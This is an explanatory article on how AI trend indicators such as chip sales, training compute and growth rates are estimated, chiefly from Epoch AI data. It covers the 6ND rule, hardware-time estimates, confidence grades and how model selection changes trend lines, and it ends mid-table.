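# How trends in AI computing, algorithms and economic effects are measured and published

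## What AI trend indicators are and who publishes them

AI trend indicators are quantities that researchers measure repeatedly, under a fixed definition, to follow how artificial intelligence develops, such as the computing power, electricity and money it uses and the number of people who use it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, published a typical one on 29 October 2026, estimating that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year doubles in 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months, so this one doubles about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, doubling in under five months. There are some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

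No company publishes the total behind this figure. Nvidia, the largest seller, has disclosed the most about its shipments, but for most chips and periods exact sales are secret, as You, Somala and Edelman (2025) explain in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. They estimate the total from revenue reports, price estimates, analysts' counts and the known size of some data centres. Anyone relying on the nine-month figure therefore needs to know what it counts, in what unit, and how far off it could be.

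### Basic terms

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. During training, a computer works through a vast number of examples and gradually adjusts the parameters until the model does its task well. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both consist of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

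AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of these operations in parallel, and a data centre is a site that houses them with their power supply and cooling. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts them in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The number of H100-equivalents is a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, which use a low-precision number format common in AI work, divided by the H100's peak rate and multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak rates come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ.

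A time series is a run of values of one indicator at successive dates. The nine-month figure, equivalent to growth of about 2.5-fold a year, tracks new capacity, meaning the chips sold in each quarter. A separate series tracks the total capacity built up so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put that total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chip production* data gave its growth as about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two rates do not conflict, since they describe different quantities over different years, but a reader cannot tell which quantity is meant when a headline quotes either rate as "the growth of AI computing".

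Some values in such a series are reported and others are estimates. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has reported the electrical power of its computing fleet as about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* converts these figures into estimates of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using assumptions about which chips OpenAI was running. Reported power grew about 9.5-fold over the two years, while estimated computing grew about 17-fold because the conversion uses a higher ratio of computing to power for the later fleet.

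A good estimate includes a range. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 422,172 H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2023, with a 90% interval from about 356,000 to 501,000. The figure of 422,172 is the raw output of a statistical model and isn't accurate to six digits. Epoch AI leaves many entries unrounded because this makes sums slightly more accurate.

### Inputs, use and effects

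Input indicators cover the computing, energy, better algorithms and money that go into building and running AI. Use indicators cover who uses AI and how much. One of the newer examples in Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* collection records ChatGPT activity from December 2022 to December 2025, using histories shared by 5,000 members of a US survey panel. Effect indicators cover the changes AI causes in employment, economic output or social life.

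The effects of AI are much harder to measure than its use, because measuring an effect requires showing that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series has examples of both. The share of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before journal review) that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. This measures use, but only use that authors disclose. In 6% of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution. That figure is closer to a measure of effect, but it does not show how much mathematics would have appeared without AI. Another item, on harm, reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Two polls make a very short series, and even if the share had risen, they could not have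 shown that AI was the cause.

Benchmarks, which test what models can do, do not fit neatly into any of these groups. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* divides the institute's work into drivers, progress and impacts, and puts benchmarks under progress. Benchmarks measure the model itself, before anyone has put it to use.

### How researchers came to track computing

The first proper time series tracked an input to AI, computing. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that later papers cite as *AI and Compute*, explains why. They wrote that three things drive AI forward, algorithms, data and computing, and that the first two are hard to track while computing is "unusually quantifiable". An outsider can work out the number of operations used in training if a paper describes the model in enough detail or gives the number of chips and the days of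 training. The unit also stays the same over the decades, so models from 1959 and 2018 can be plotted on the same chart. Measuring use requires surveying people or obtaining a company's logs, and measuring effects also requires establishing what would have happened otherwise.

As a second reason, Amodei and Hernandez argued that more computing led predictably to better performance within many fields, so the amount of computing could serve as a rough stand-in for capability. Their own appendix shows how rough this measure is. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, used about 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Google's earlier neural translation system used 79 petaflop/s-days, nearly 900 times as much. A chart of only the largest training runs would have left out the transformer, despite its importance.

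They based their trend on 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet, an image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Doubling every two years would have produced about a sixfold rise over the same period of roughly five years. In 2019, Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled roughly every two years until 2012, with little sign of the booms and busts in AI funding.

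In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to the earlier count and argued that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. Estimates of the doubling time for training compute therefore ranged from 3.4 months to two years or more.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) tried to settle this in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, using a much larger dataset of 123 milestone systems. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. From late 2015 they also saw a separate group of very large models, which started with two to three orders of magnitude more compute than the rest and doubled about every ten months. The earlier analyses had few data points and fitted a single line to what may have been two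 groups. That plausibly explains why they disagreed, but the evidence for two groups is thin. The main estimate for the large models was based on 16 systems. Sevilla and colleagues first picked the group by intuition and justified it afterwards with a statistical threshold, and they wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

Henshall's (2024) *Time* profile, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, describes how Jaime Sevilla, then a doctoral student in Aberdeen, noticed in 2020 that nobody was analysing these trends systematically. Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos began combing through hundreds of papers in their spare time to build the dataset, and volunteers joined them. After the paper's success, the group set up Epoch AI in April 2022. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* names seven founders and gives the organisation's purpose as improving forecasts of AI systems that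 would affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) counted 21 full-time staff and $5 million in spending for the year.

### What Epoch AI and others publish

Epoch AI's public data hub opened with two datasets, one covering over 800 notable models and the other over 180 large-scale models. Its current catalogue lists many more datasets, and most still concern inputs.

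| Database | Kind | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Input | More than 3,200 systems since 1950, with training compute, parameters, data, cost and hardware |
| GPU clusters | Input | More than 500 large groups of linked AI chips |
| Machine learning hardware | Input | More than 170 AI chips, with specifications and prices |
| AI chip sales, owners, users and components | Input | Estimated sales, who holds the chips, which developers use them, and the parts that go into them |
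| AI data centres | Input | Location, power capacity and construction dates, from satellite images and permits |
| AI companies | Mostly input | Revenue, funding, staff and computing capacity |
| Benchmarks | Capability | Results on more than 40 tests |
| Polling on AI usage | Use | Surveys, with waves in March and July 2026 |
| Cyber vulnerabilities | Possible effect | Counts and severity of reported software and hardware flaws since 2020 |

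Quoted trend lines rarely use all 3,200 models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines several subsets. Notable models meet published criteria for importance, frontier models were among the top ten by training compute when they were released, and large-scale models took at least 10²³ FLOP to train.

The best-known annual compilation is the AI Index, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), it has followed the field since 2017, and a steering committee of academics and industry experts has directed it. The 2026 edition, the ninth, has nine chapters, with subjects including economics, education, medicine and public opinion, according to the United Nations University (UNU) summary *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*. The AI Index covers a wider range than Epoch AI, but the two overlap on notable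 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch AI's dataset for these models and warns that the selection is manual and is not a census. Because the data is the same, agreement between the two on a trend in these models is not independent confirmation. The co-chairs of the AI Index also observe that the leading AI companies are disclosing less, which affects estimates of computing because the early ones relied on details given in papers.

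Our World in Data republishes data series on many world trends, including AI, and the firm Artificial Analysis tests models. Commercial analysts such as SemiAnalysis and Omdia estimate chip volumes. Epoch AI uses their numbers in its own estimates, though the analysts do not always publish complete figures. For example, SemiAnalysis has shown how fast Amazon's chip output grew without publishing the absolute volumes, as You and colleagues note.

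### Who relies on the figures

The European Union's AI Act and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, both set a threshold for training compute, in FLOP, above which a model faced stricter requirements. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, told Henshall that Epoch AI's database had been invaluable for such efforts and that no other was as exhaustive. Heim was a member of Epoch AI's founding group, so he is not a fully independent judge, but regulators do need such data because training compute grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. If a threshold were set at ten times the compute of the largest training run to date, the first model would cross it after about 17 months at that pace, or 15 to 20 months across the interval. A legislator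 who wants the rule to keep covering only a few developers therefore has to raise the threshold over time. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) gives this as an example of a consequence the institute might point out without recommending a policy.

Forecasters also take growth rates from Epoch AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when very capable AI might arrive, told Epoch AI that his group had used its index of model capabilities to set the rate of software progress in a forthcoming model. The impact report also lists citations by the US Federal Reserve, the International Energy Agency and the *Financial Times*, and paid consultations for the EU AI Office and the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater Associates. Epoch AI compiled this list itself, in a document that also asks for donations, so the list is better evidence of who uses the data than of how much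 the data affected their decisions. Because so many organisations use the same data, an error in one dataset can appear in a forecast, a newspaper and a government report, and readers can mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

A national statistical office can usually require companies by law to answer its surveys, and in return it keeps their individual answers confidential. Epoch AI can't compel answers, so it asks companies for data or uses satellite images and information that companies and regulators make public. When a company doesn't provide data, Epoch AI either accounts for the missing data in its error range or leaves it out of the dataset. For example, it tracks the chips of five large designers and omits those of smaller ones.

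Epoch AI can publish faster than a statistical office because it does not have to wait for a complete set of returns, and it can give a range soon after the quarter ends. Its *AI chips* listing shows updates to three chip databases between 12 and 24 November 2026. It can also change what it covers as the field changes. In 2025 Epoch AI described itself as changing focus fairly often, and for 2026 it planned to concentrate on the most advanced models and give less attention to the rest. That is a sensible use of a small staff, but it makes a time series harder to interpret. When a statistical office changes what it covers, it will often run the old and new versions side by side for a while so that users can see how much the change affects the figures. Without that overlap, a shift in the trend may reflect a change in AI or a change in the database, and readers have to check the documentation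 to find out which.

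## Estimating the computing used to train a model

In November 2026 Epoch AI's database listed 3,731 models and gave a training compute figure for 1,429 of them (38%). When a developer publishes a total, Epoch AI records it. Otherwise it prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and training data. If it can't do that, it multiplies the time the chips ran by their speed. When it knows too little for either calculation, it infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores.

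Even a published total has to be checked, because papers count operations differently. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of its database documentation, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chip makers do when they quote speeds. Some papers count the pair as one, so their totals have to be doubled to be comparable with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI makes no adjustment for numerical precision, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

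### Counting the operations

A model's parameters are mostly multipliers. When the model processes a piece of training data, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to improve it, and here each parameter needs two calculations of the same size. One finds how a change in the parameter would alter the error, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore costs four operations per parameter, and the two passes together cost six. Language models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so for them the rule is:

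training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Researchers usually shorten the rule to *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens processed, including repeats.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many blocks, so *N* has to be the number of parameters active for each token. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion of them per token, putting the full 400 billion into the formula overstates its training compute tenfold.

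The rule can also overestimate the computing used to train small models. Epoch AI counted the operations in the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and got about 3.1 × 10⁸ per token for the forward pass. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, which gives a total of 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to the roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ that OpenAI published in 2018. The rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, over a third more than the layer-by-layer count, because about 60 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in lookup tables that turn words into numbers, and looking up a number takes no arithmetic. Such tables hold only about 1% of the parameters in today's largest models.

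### Multiplying chip time by speed

The hardware route multiplies four things: the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the training run achieved. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day or any equivalent combination. A V100 can perform 125 × 10¹² operations per second in 16-bit format, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30% utilization:

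2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Only the chip time comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI assumed the 30% and the 16-bit format, the latter because a large company would probably have used it in 2020.

Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI considers 30–50% of peak speed typical for large training runs, but few developers publish their own figure. Malik (2026) profiled Epoch AI's main file for a student report, *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*, and found a value for only 61 of 3,237 models. Those values ran from 17% to 56% and averaged 37%. Developers with efficient training runs have more reason to publish the number, so the average across all models may be lower.

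An assumed utilization can be far from the real one. *BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting ordinary language models into ones that generate text by diffusion, assumed 40% utilization to estimate how long earlier models had taken to train. Its estimate for the diffusion model LLaDA was 77,519 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the most common type of AI chip. LLaDA's developers had reported 130,000, which implies a utilization of 23.9%. *BYOD* uses that percentage to check its assumption, not as a measurement, because 6*ND* can miss some of the computing that unusual training methods require.

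The second case, *EngGPT2* (2026), is a technical report on a language model of the same name, whose developers did measure utilization. They multiplied GPU-hours by the achieved speed for each phase of training to get a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. Over about 250,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, that averages roughly 20% of the A100's 16-bit peak. An outsider who knew only the hours and assumed 40% utilization would have estimated twice the total. The report is unclear about one phase, which it gives as about 2,000 GPU-hours and also as about 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs, which could be as many as 10,240 GPU-hours. This hardly affects the total, because the first and longest phase took 235,000 GPU-hours.

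### One model estimated both ways

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is one of the few very large models with enough published detail for both calculations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It also reports that each H100 chip achieved 380 to 430 × 10¹² operations per second, a utilization of 38–43%, depending on the stage of training. The model information on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists the training time as 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. The last line of this table uses an achieved speed of 400 × 10¹² operations per second.

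| Method | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's figure | Reported by Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Counting with 6*ND* | 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² | 3.79 × 10²⁵ |
| Counting with attention included | 2.65 × 10¹² per token × 15.6 × 10¹² | 4.14 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware time | 30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 × 400 × 10¹² | 4.44 × 10²⁵ |

The match between the first two lines is weak evidence that either is right, because Meta very probably got its figure from the same formula. The hardware estimate is more independent, and it is 17% higher than the count.

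About half of that gap comes from attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with others in the same passage. Attention takes more computing as the passage gets longer, and 6*ND* leaves it out. In its instructions for testing its chips on this model, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for a passage of 8,192 tokens. That is 2.65 × 10¹² per token, or 9% more than 6*ND* gives.

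Two further details could account for the rest. Late in training, Meta used about 800 billion tokens to teach the model to handle longer passages, raising the length in six stages from about 8,000 tokens to about 128,000. By Nvidia's formula, a token in a full-length passage takes more than twice as much computing as one in a passage of 8,192. If all 800 billion tokens had been in full-length passages, the count would rise to about 4.4 × 10²⁵, or 4.6 × 10²⁵ if they came on top of the 15.6 trillion. The actual increase is smaller because most of the stages used shorter passages.

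The hardware estimate may also include lost time. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and reported that useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the 30.84 million GPU-hours include the stoppages, the hardware estimate could fall to as little as 4.0 × 10²⁵. Together these corrections more than cover the gap, so the published figures aren't enough to determine how much each one contributed. The gap makes little difference for most purposes, since frontier training compute growing fivefold a year rises by 17% in about five weeks.

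The count is sometimes the higher of the two estimates. For the earlier Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI's notes give 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by counting and 7.7 × 10²³ from hardware time at an assumed 40% utilization.

A wrong guess about the number format would have caused a larger error than any of these. The H100's peak is 989 × 10¹² operations per second in the 16-bit format that Meta used and 1,979 × 10¹² in 8-bit. Assuming 8-bit training at the same utilization would therefore have doubled the hardware estimate. Utilization also depends on the format. In Nvidia's tests on 576 H100s, Llama 3.1 405B ran at 55% of peak in 16-bit and 44% in 8-bit, although the 8-bit version was faster, taking 62 days per trillion tokens instead of 98. Someone who doesn't know the format has to guess peak speed and utilization together.

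### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the chips that trained it, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute it knows. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median of these values. Better algorithms let newer models reach the same score with less compute, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

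To test the method, Epoch AI left out each model with known compute in turn and estimated its compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third too low, while the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true value. The test covers only models whose developers disclosed enough to establish the true figure, and the method may do worse on models whose developers disclosed less, which are the ones Epoch AI needs it for.

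The methods give different estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI's list of the largest models, last analysed in mid-2025, gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, estimated from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's separate analysis of OpenAI's spending estimated that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Assuming 16-bit training, the hardware formula gives 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the low end of both ranges and 30% utilization. With values from the middle of the ranges and 40% utilization, it gives about 2.6 × 10²⁶, four times the benchmark estimate. The hardware figures are also rough, but Epoch AI wrote that it had better evidence about GPT-4.5's chips and training time than about its total compute.

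Estimating training compute from benchmark scores does not work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. These models do a lot of extra computing while they answer, and their scores depend partly on it, so a curve fitted to ordinary models would misstate their training compute.

A study of how compute affects benchmark scores has to exclude models whose compute was estimated from such scores. Including them would add points close to the fitted curve and make the relationship look tighter than it is. It would also hide better algorithms. If a developer reached a given score with half the usual compute, the estimate would be about twice the compute actually used. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter these entries out.

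### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives nearly every record one of three main confidence grades. The true value should have a 90% chance of lying within a factor of about 3 of the recorded one for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". A Speculative estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore spans about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly a thousandfold range. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates these definitions of the grades to June 2024.

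A single confidence grade covers a model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and it reflects the least certain of the values recorded. A model with a well-documented training run can therefore get a low grade because its dataset size is uncertain. A model graded Confident may also have no compute estimate, since about 95% of records have a grade but only 38% have a compute figure.

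Epoch AI grades each estimate by which inputs it had to assume and how much those assumptions could change the result. Values that are reported, or calculated entirely from reported inputs, are graded Confident. An estimate that assumes a utilization between 30% and 50% is normally Confident too, because the choice within that range changes the result by a factor of at most 1.7. The estimate for MedBERT, a model for medical records, is graded Likely. The MedBERT paper reports one week of training on one V100 but not the number format or whether training used the chip's faster matrix circuits, and those details could change the compute by a factor of four.

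Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, because OpenAI did not publish the training details and the figure depends on secondhand reports. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At 30–50% utilization in 16-bit format, that gives 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that contains Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. The estimate would easily qualify as Confident if the inputs were certain, but the lower grade allows for the chance that the leak is wrong.

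Epoch AI has not graded GPT-4 consistently, though. Its mid-2025 list of the largest models uses the labels "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative", and puts GPT-4 under "Low-precision". On the charts, Epoch AI marks Speculative points with a small question mark. Because the grading is inconsistent, anyone who relies on a single estimate should read its notes.

### Training that the total may leave out

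Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions and solve problems, often through reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's successful attempts at tasks. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Leaving out post-training therefore lowered the total by about 1%.

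Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months. Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to last not much more than a year, but by then an estimate based on pre-training alone could miss half or more of the training compute.

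Post-training is also harder to estimate. During reinforcement learning the model generates many attempts, so the size of the original text collection is a poor guide to the computing used. Chips also run less efficiently. EngGPT2's developers reported low utilization in post-training, which they attributed to text generation, small batches and frequent pauses to synchronise the chips. Post-training took only about 4,000 of their GPU-hours, so the effect on their total was small. For a model with a long reinforcement learning stage, the usual assumption of 30–50% utilization could be badly wrong.

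Epoch AI's records can't yet fill this gap. In November 2026 only 260 of the 3,731 models had a compute figure for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A separate column for post-training compute had a single entry when Malik examined the file in March. One page of the documentation defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, but another puts fine-tuning in its own column. Users can't assume that the main figure for a recent model includes its reinforcement learning.

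When Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute, it counts the training run that produced the released model but not the experiments that led up to it. It judged that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 by this definition, but probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included. It roughly estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also notes that its definition does not settle whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data.

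### Less disclosure and fewer estimates

All of these methods work better when developers publish details, and leading developers are publishing fewer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers' openness each year, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Training compute was among the subjects they were most secretive about. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Individual cases are better evidence of the decline. Stanford University (2025) reported that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship, after documenting Llama 3.1 so fully, and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came out late. Even developers who provide details may write only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data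 points.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list shows the effect. It names 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and eight of them have no compute estimate. Developers released or announced twelve of the 33 in 2025:

| Grade | Estimate available (FLOP) | No estimate |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision | Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶), Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2 × 10²⁵), Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10²⁵) | None |
| Low-precision | GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10²⁵), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10²⁵) | None |
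| Speculative | Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶), Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0 × 10²⁵) | GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 |

Seven of the twelve models have an estimate, but only three have the top grade, and none of those is from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Behemoth was still in training, so its figure was preliminary. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's comments that the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which it converted into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Google's two Gemini models were on the list only because their performance and Google's computing resources made training on that scale likely.

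Less direct evidence for 2026 suggests that coverage has become thinner. Between March and November the database grew by 494 models, but the number with a compute figure rose by only 50. Some of the additions may be older models, so these are not counts of 2026 releases. The number of frontier models, which can't be ranked without a compute estimate, rose from 137 to 138 over the same months. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Without figures from the developers, the database can't show whether any later run was larger.

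## Choosing which models to count and calculating the growth rate

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* web page, last updated on 5 November 2026, still gives the growth of training compute as fivefold a year, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. This rate is for the top five models by training compute, and Epoch AI has published a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for it. Other selections from the same database have produced rates from 3.3-fold to almost 11-fold a year. People who agree on the compute of every model can still publish very different growth rates if they count different models or fit a different line.

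### How a model gets into the database

Epoch AI includes a model in its database only if reliable documentation shows that it exists and matters to machine learning. The model must also learn from data and have been trained. Epoch AI therefore includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, but excludes a historically important theory of such systems because it came without a trained model.

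The stricter label of notable model applied to 1,128 of the 3,731 models in November 2026. A model earns it by meeting any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
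- historical significance
- similar importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

Some of these criteria leave a lot of room for judgement. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a peer-reviewed paper with the benchmark as a key result. But Epoch AI also accepted GraphCast, a weather model, because it beat other weather models on a database that isn't itself a benchmark.

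When a developer releases a family of related models, the version with the most compute gets preference. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, in use in early 2024, told contributors to mark the smaller versions for exclusion from statistics so that a design released in many sizes wouldn't carry too much weight.

Epoch AI runs an automated web search for new models every week, and its staff add others from papers, news coverage and developers' announcements. It aims to add major models within two weeks and the most prominent ones within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The last few months of a chart therefore show mostly prominent models, which tend to be large.

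Coverage is also uneven across periods and fields. Epoch AI considers its coverage most thorough from 2018 onwards, and in June 2026 the database held 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from that period. It held 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018, and 215 models of all kinds from before 2010, mostly ones mentioned in textbooks and reviews. In every period, coverage is probably worse for specialised fields such as audio generation than for language and vision. The early part of a chart that starts in 1950 therefore mostly shows models that later writers found important, which may not be typical of what researchers were training at the time.

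### Rules that change the series

The citation threshold used to be 1,000. By June 2026 the documentation listed 5,000, although the questions and answers on Epoch AI's data page still listed 1,000 in November. The changelog that Epoch AI had published by May has no entry for the change. A higher threshold affects recent papers most, because citations take years to build up. The recent models that still qualify do so mostly through cost, performance or popularity, and such models are usually large. Raising the threshold could therefore make notable models appear to grow faster even if AI itself had not changed.

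The definition of a frontier model has changed at least twice. In 2022 the database's researchers selected models whose compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window, on a logarithmic scale. In 2024 Epoch AI switched to models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. It applied both rules to the same data for 2010 to May 2024 and found growth of 3.7-fold a year with the old rule and 5.3-fold with the new one. Compounded over a decade, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of 36.

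Epoch AI then changed the rule on its data page from the top ten to the top five, between late July and early October 2026. This probably had little effect on the growth rate, which stayed between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold when Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top five to the top 20 in 2024. The number of frontier models barely changed between March and November, although a cut from ten to five should have removed many. The written definition and the data probably changed at different times, so anyone comparing two downloads should recalculate the ranking from the compute figures and release dates.

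The threshold for large-scale models is fixed at 10²³ FLOP. It was close to the record in 2020, when only two models passed it. According to Epoch AI, more than 40 models released in 2023 passed it, and by November 2026 the database listed 521 that had or might have. Grok 4 was trained with about 5,000 times as much compute as the threshold. A fixed threshold is useful for estimating how many models a regulation would cover, but it is a poor basis for a growth rate. In the early years it includes only the leading models, and later it also includes a growing number of models far behind them, which lowers the measured growth rate.

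A ranking avoids this problem because it always picks models near the top, but it only works if the compute of the largest models is known. When a developer keeps the figure for a very large model secret, a smaller model takes its place in the top five and the frontier looks lower than it is.

Epoch AI avoided the notable subset for a different reason when it compared Chinese models with those from elsewhere. Chinese models have been less likely to meet the notability criteria, so a notable-only sample would have misrepresented their trend. Epoch AI used the full dataset as of 7 January 2025, ranked each group separately and kept the models that were in their group's top ten at release. It then narrowed the sample to language and multimodal models released since 2018, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Selecting language models before ranking them would have included small early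 ones that were still catching up with the rest of the field, which would have made the trend steeper. Chinese models grew 2.9-fold a year from late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold for the others.

Yearly medians are even more sensitive to the sample. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, reports that the median training compute of notable models rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 but only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. The paper attributes the jump to the arrival of large language models and uses 1.35 as its annual growth factor. Over the two years, though, the median rose about 64-fold, or eightfold a year. Neither 48 nor 1.35 is a good measure of the underlying pace, since a median can jump when a few small models drop out of the sample.

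### Fitting the line

Something that grows by the same factor every year makes a steep curve on an ordinary chart and a straight line on a logarithmic one. If compute starts at *C*₀ and grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

log₁₀ *C* = log₁₀ *C*₀ + *t* × log₁₀ *g*

The analyst takes the logarithm of each model's compute, plots it against the release date and fits a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Using logarithms stops the largest models from dominating the fit, because an estimate that is three times too high moves a point up by the same distance at 10²³ FLOP as at 10²⁶.

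Five of the largest models of recent years are enough to show the calculation, using Epoch AI's estimates:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
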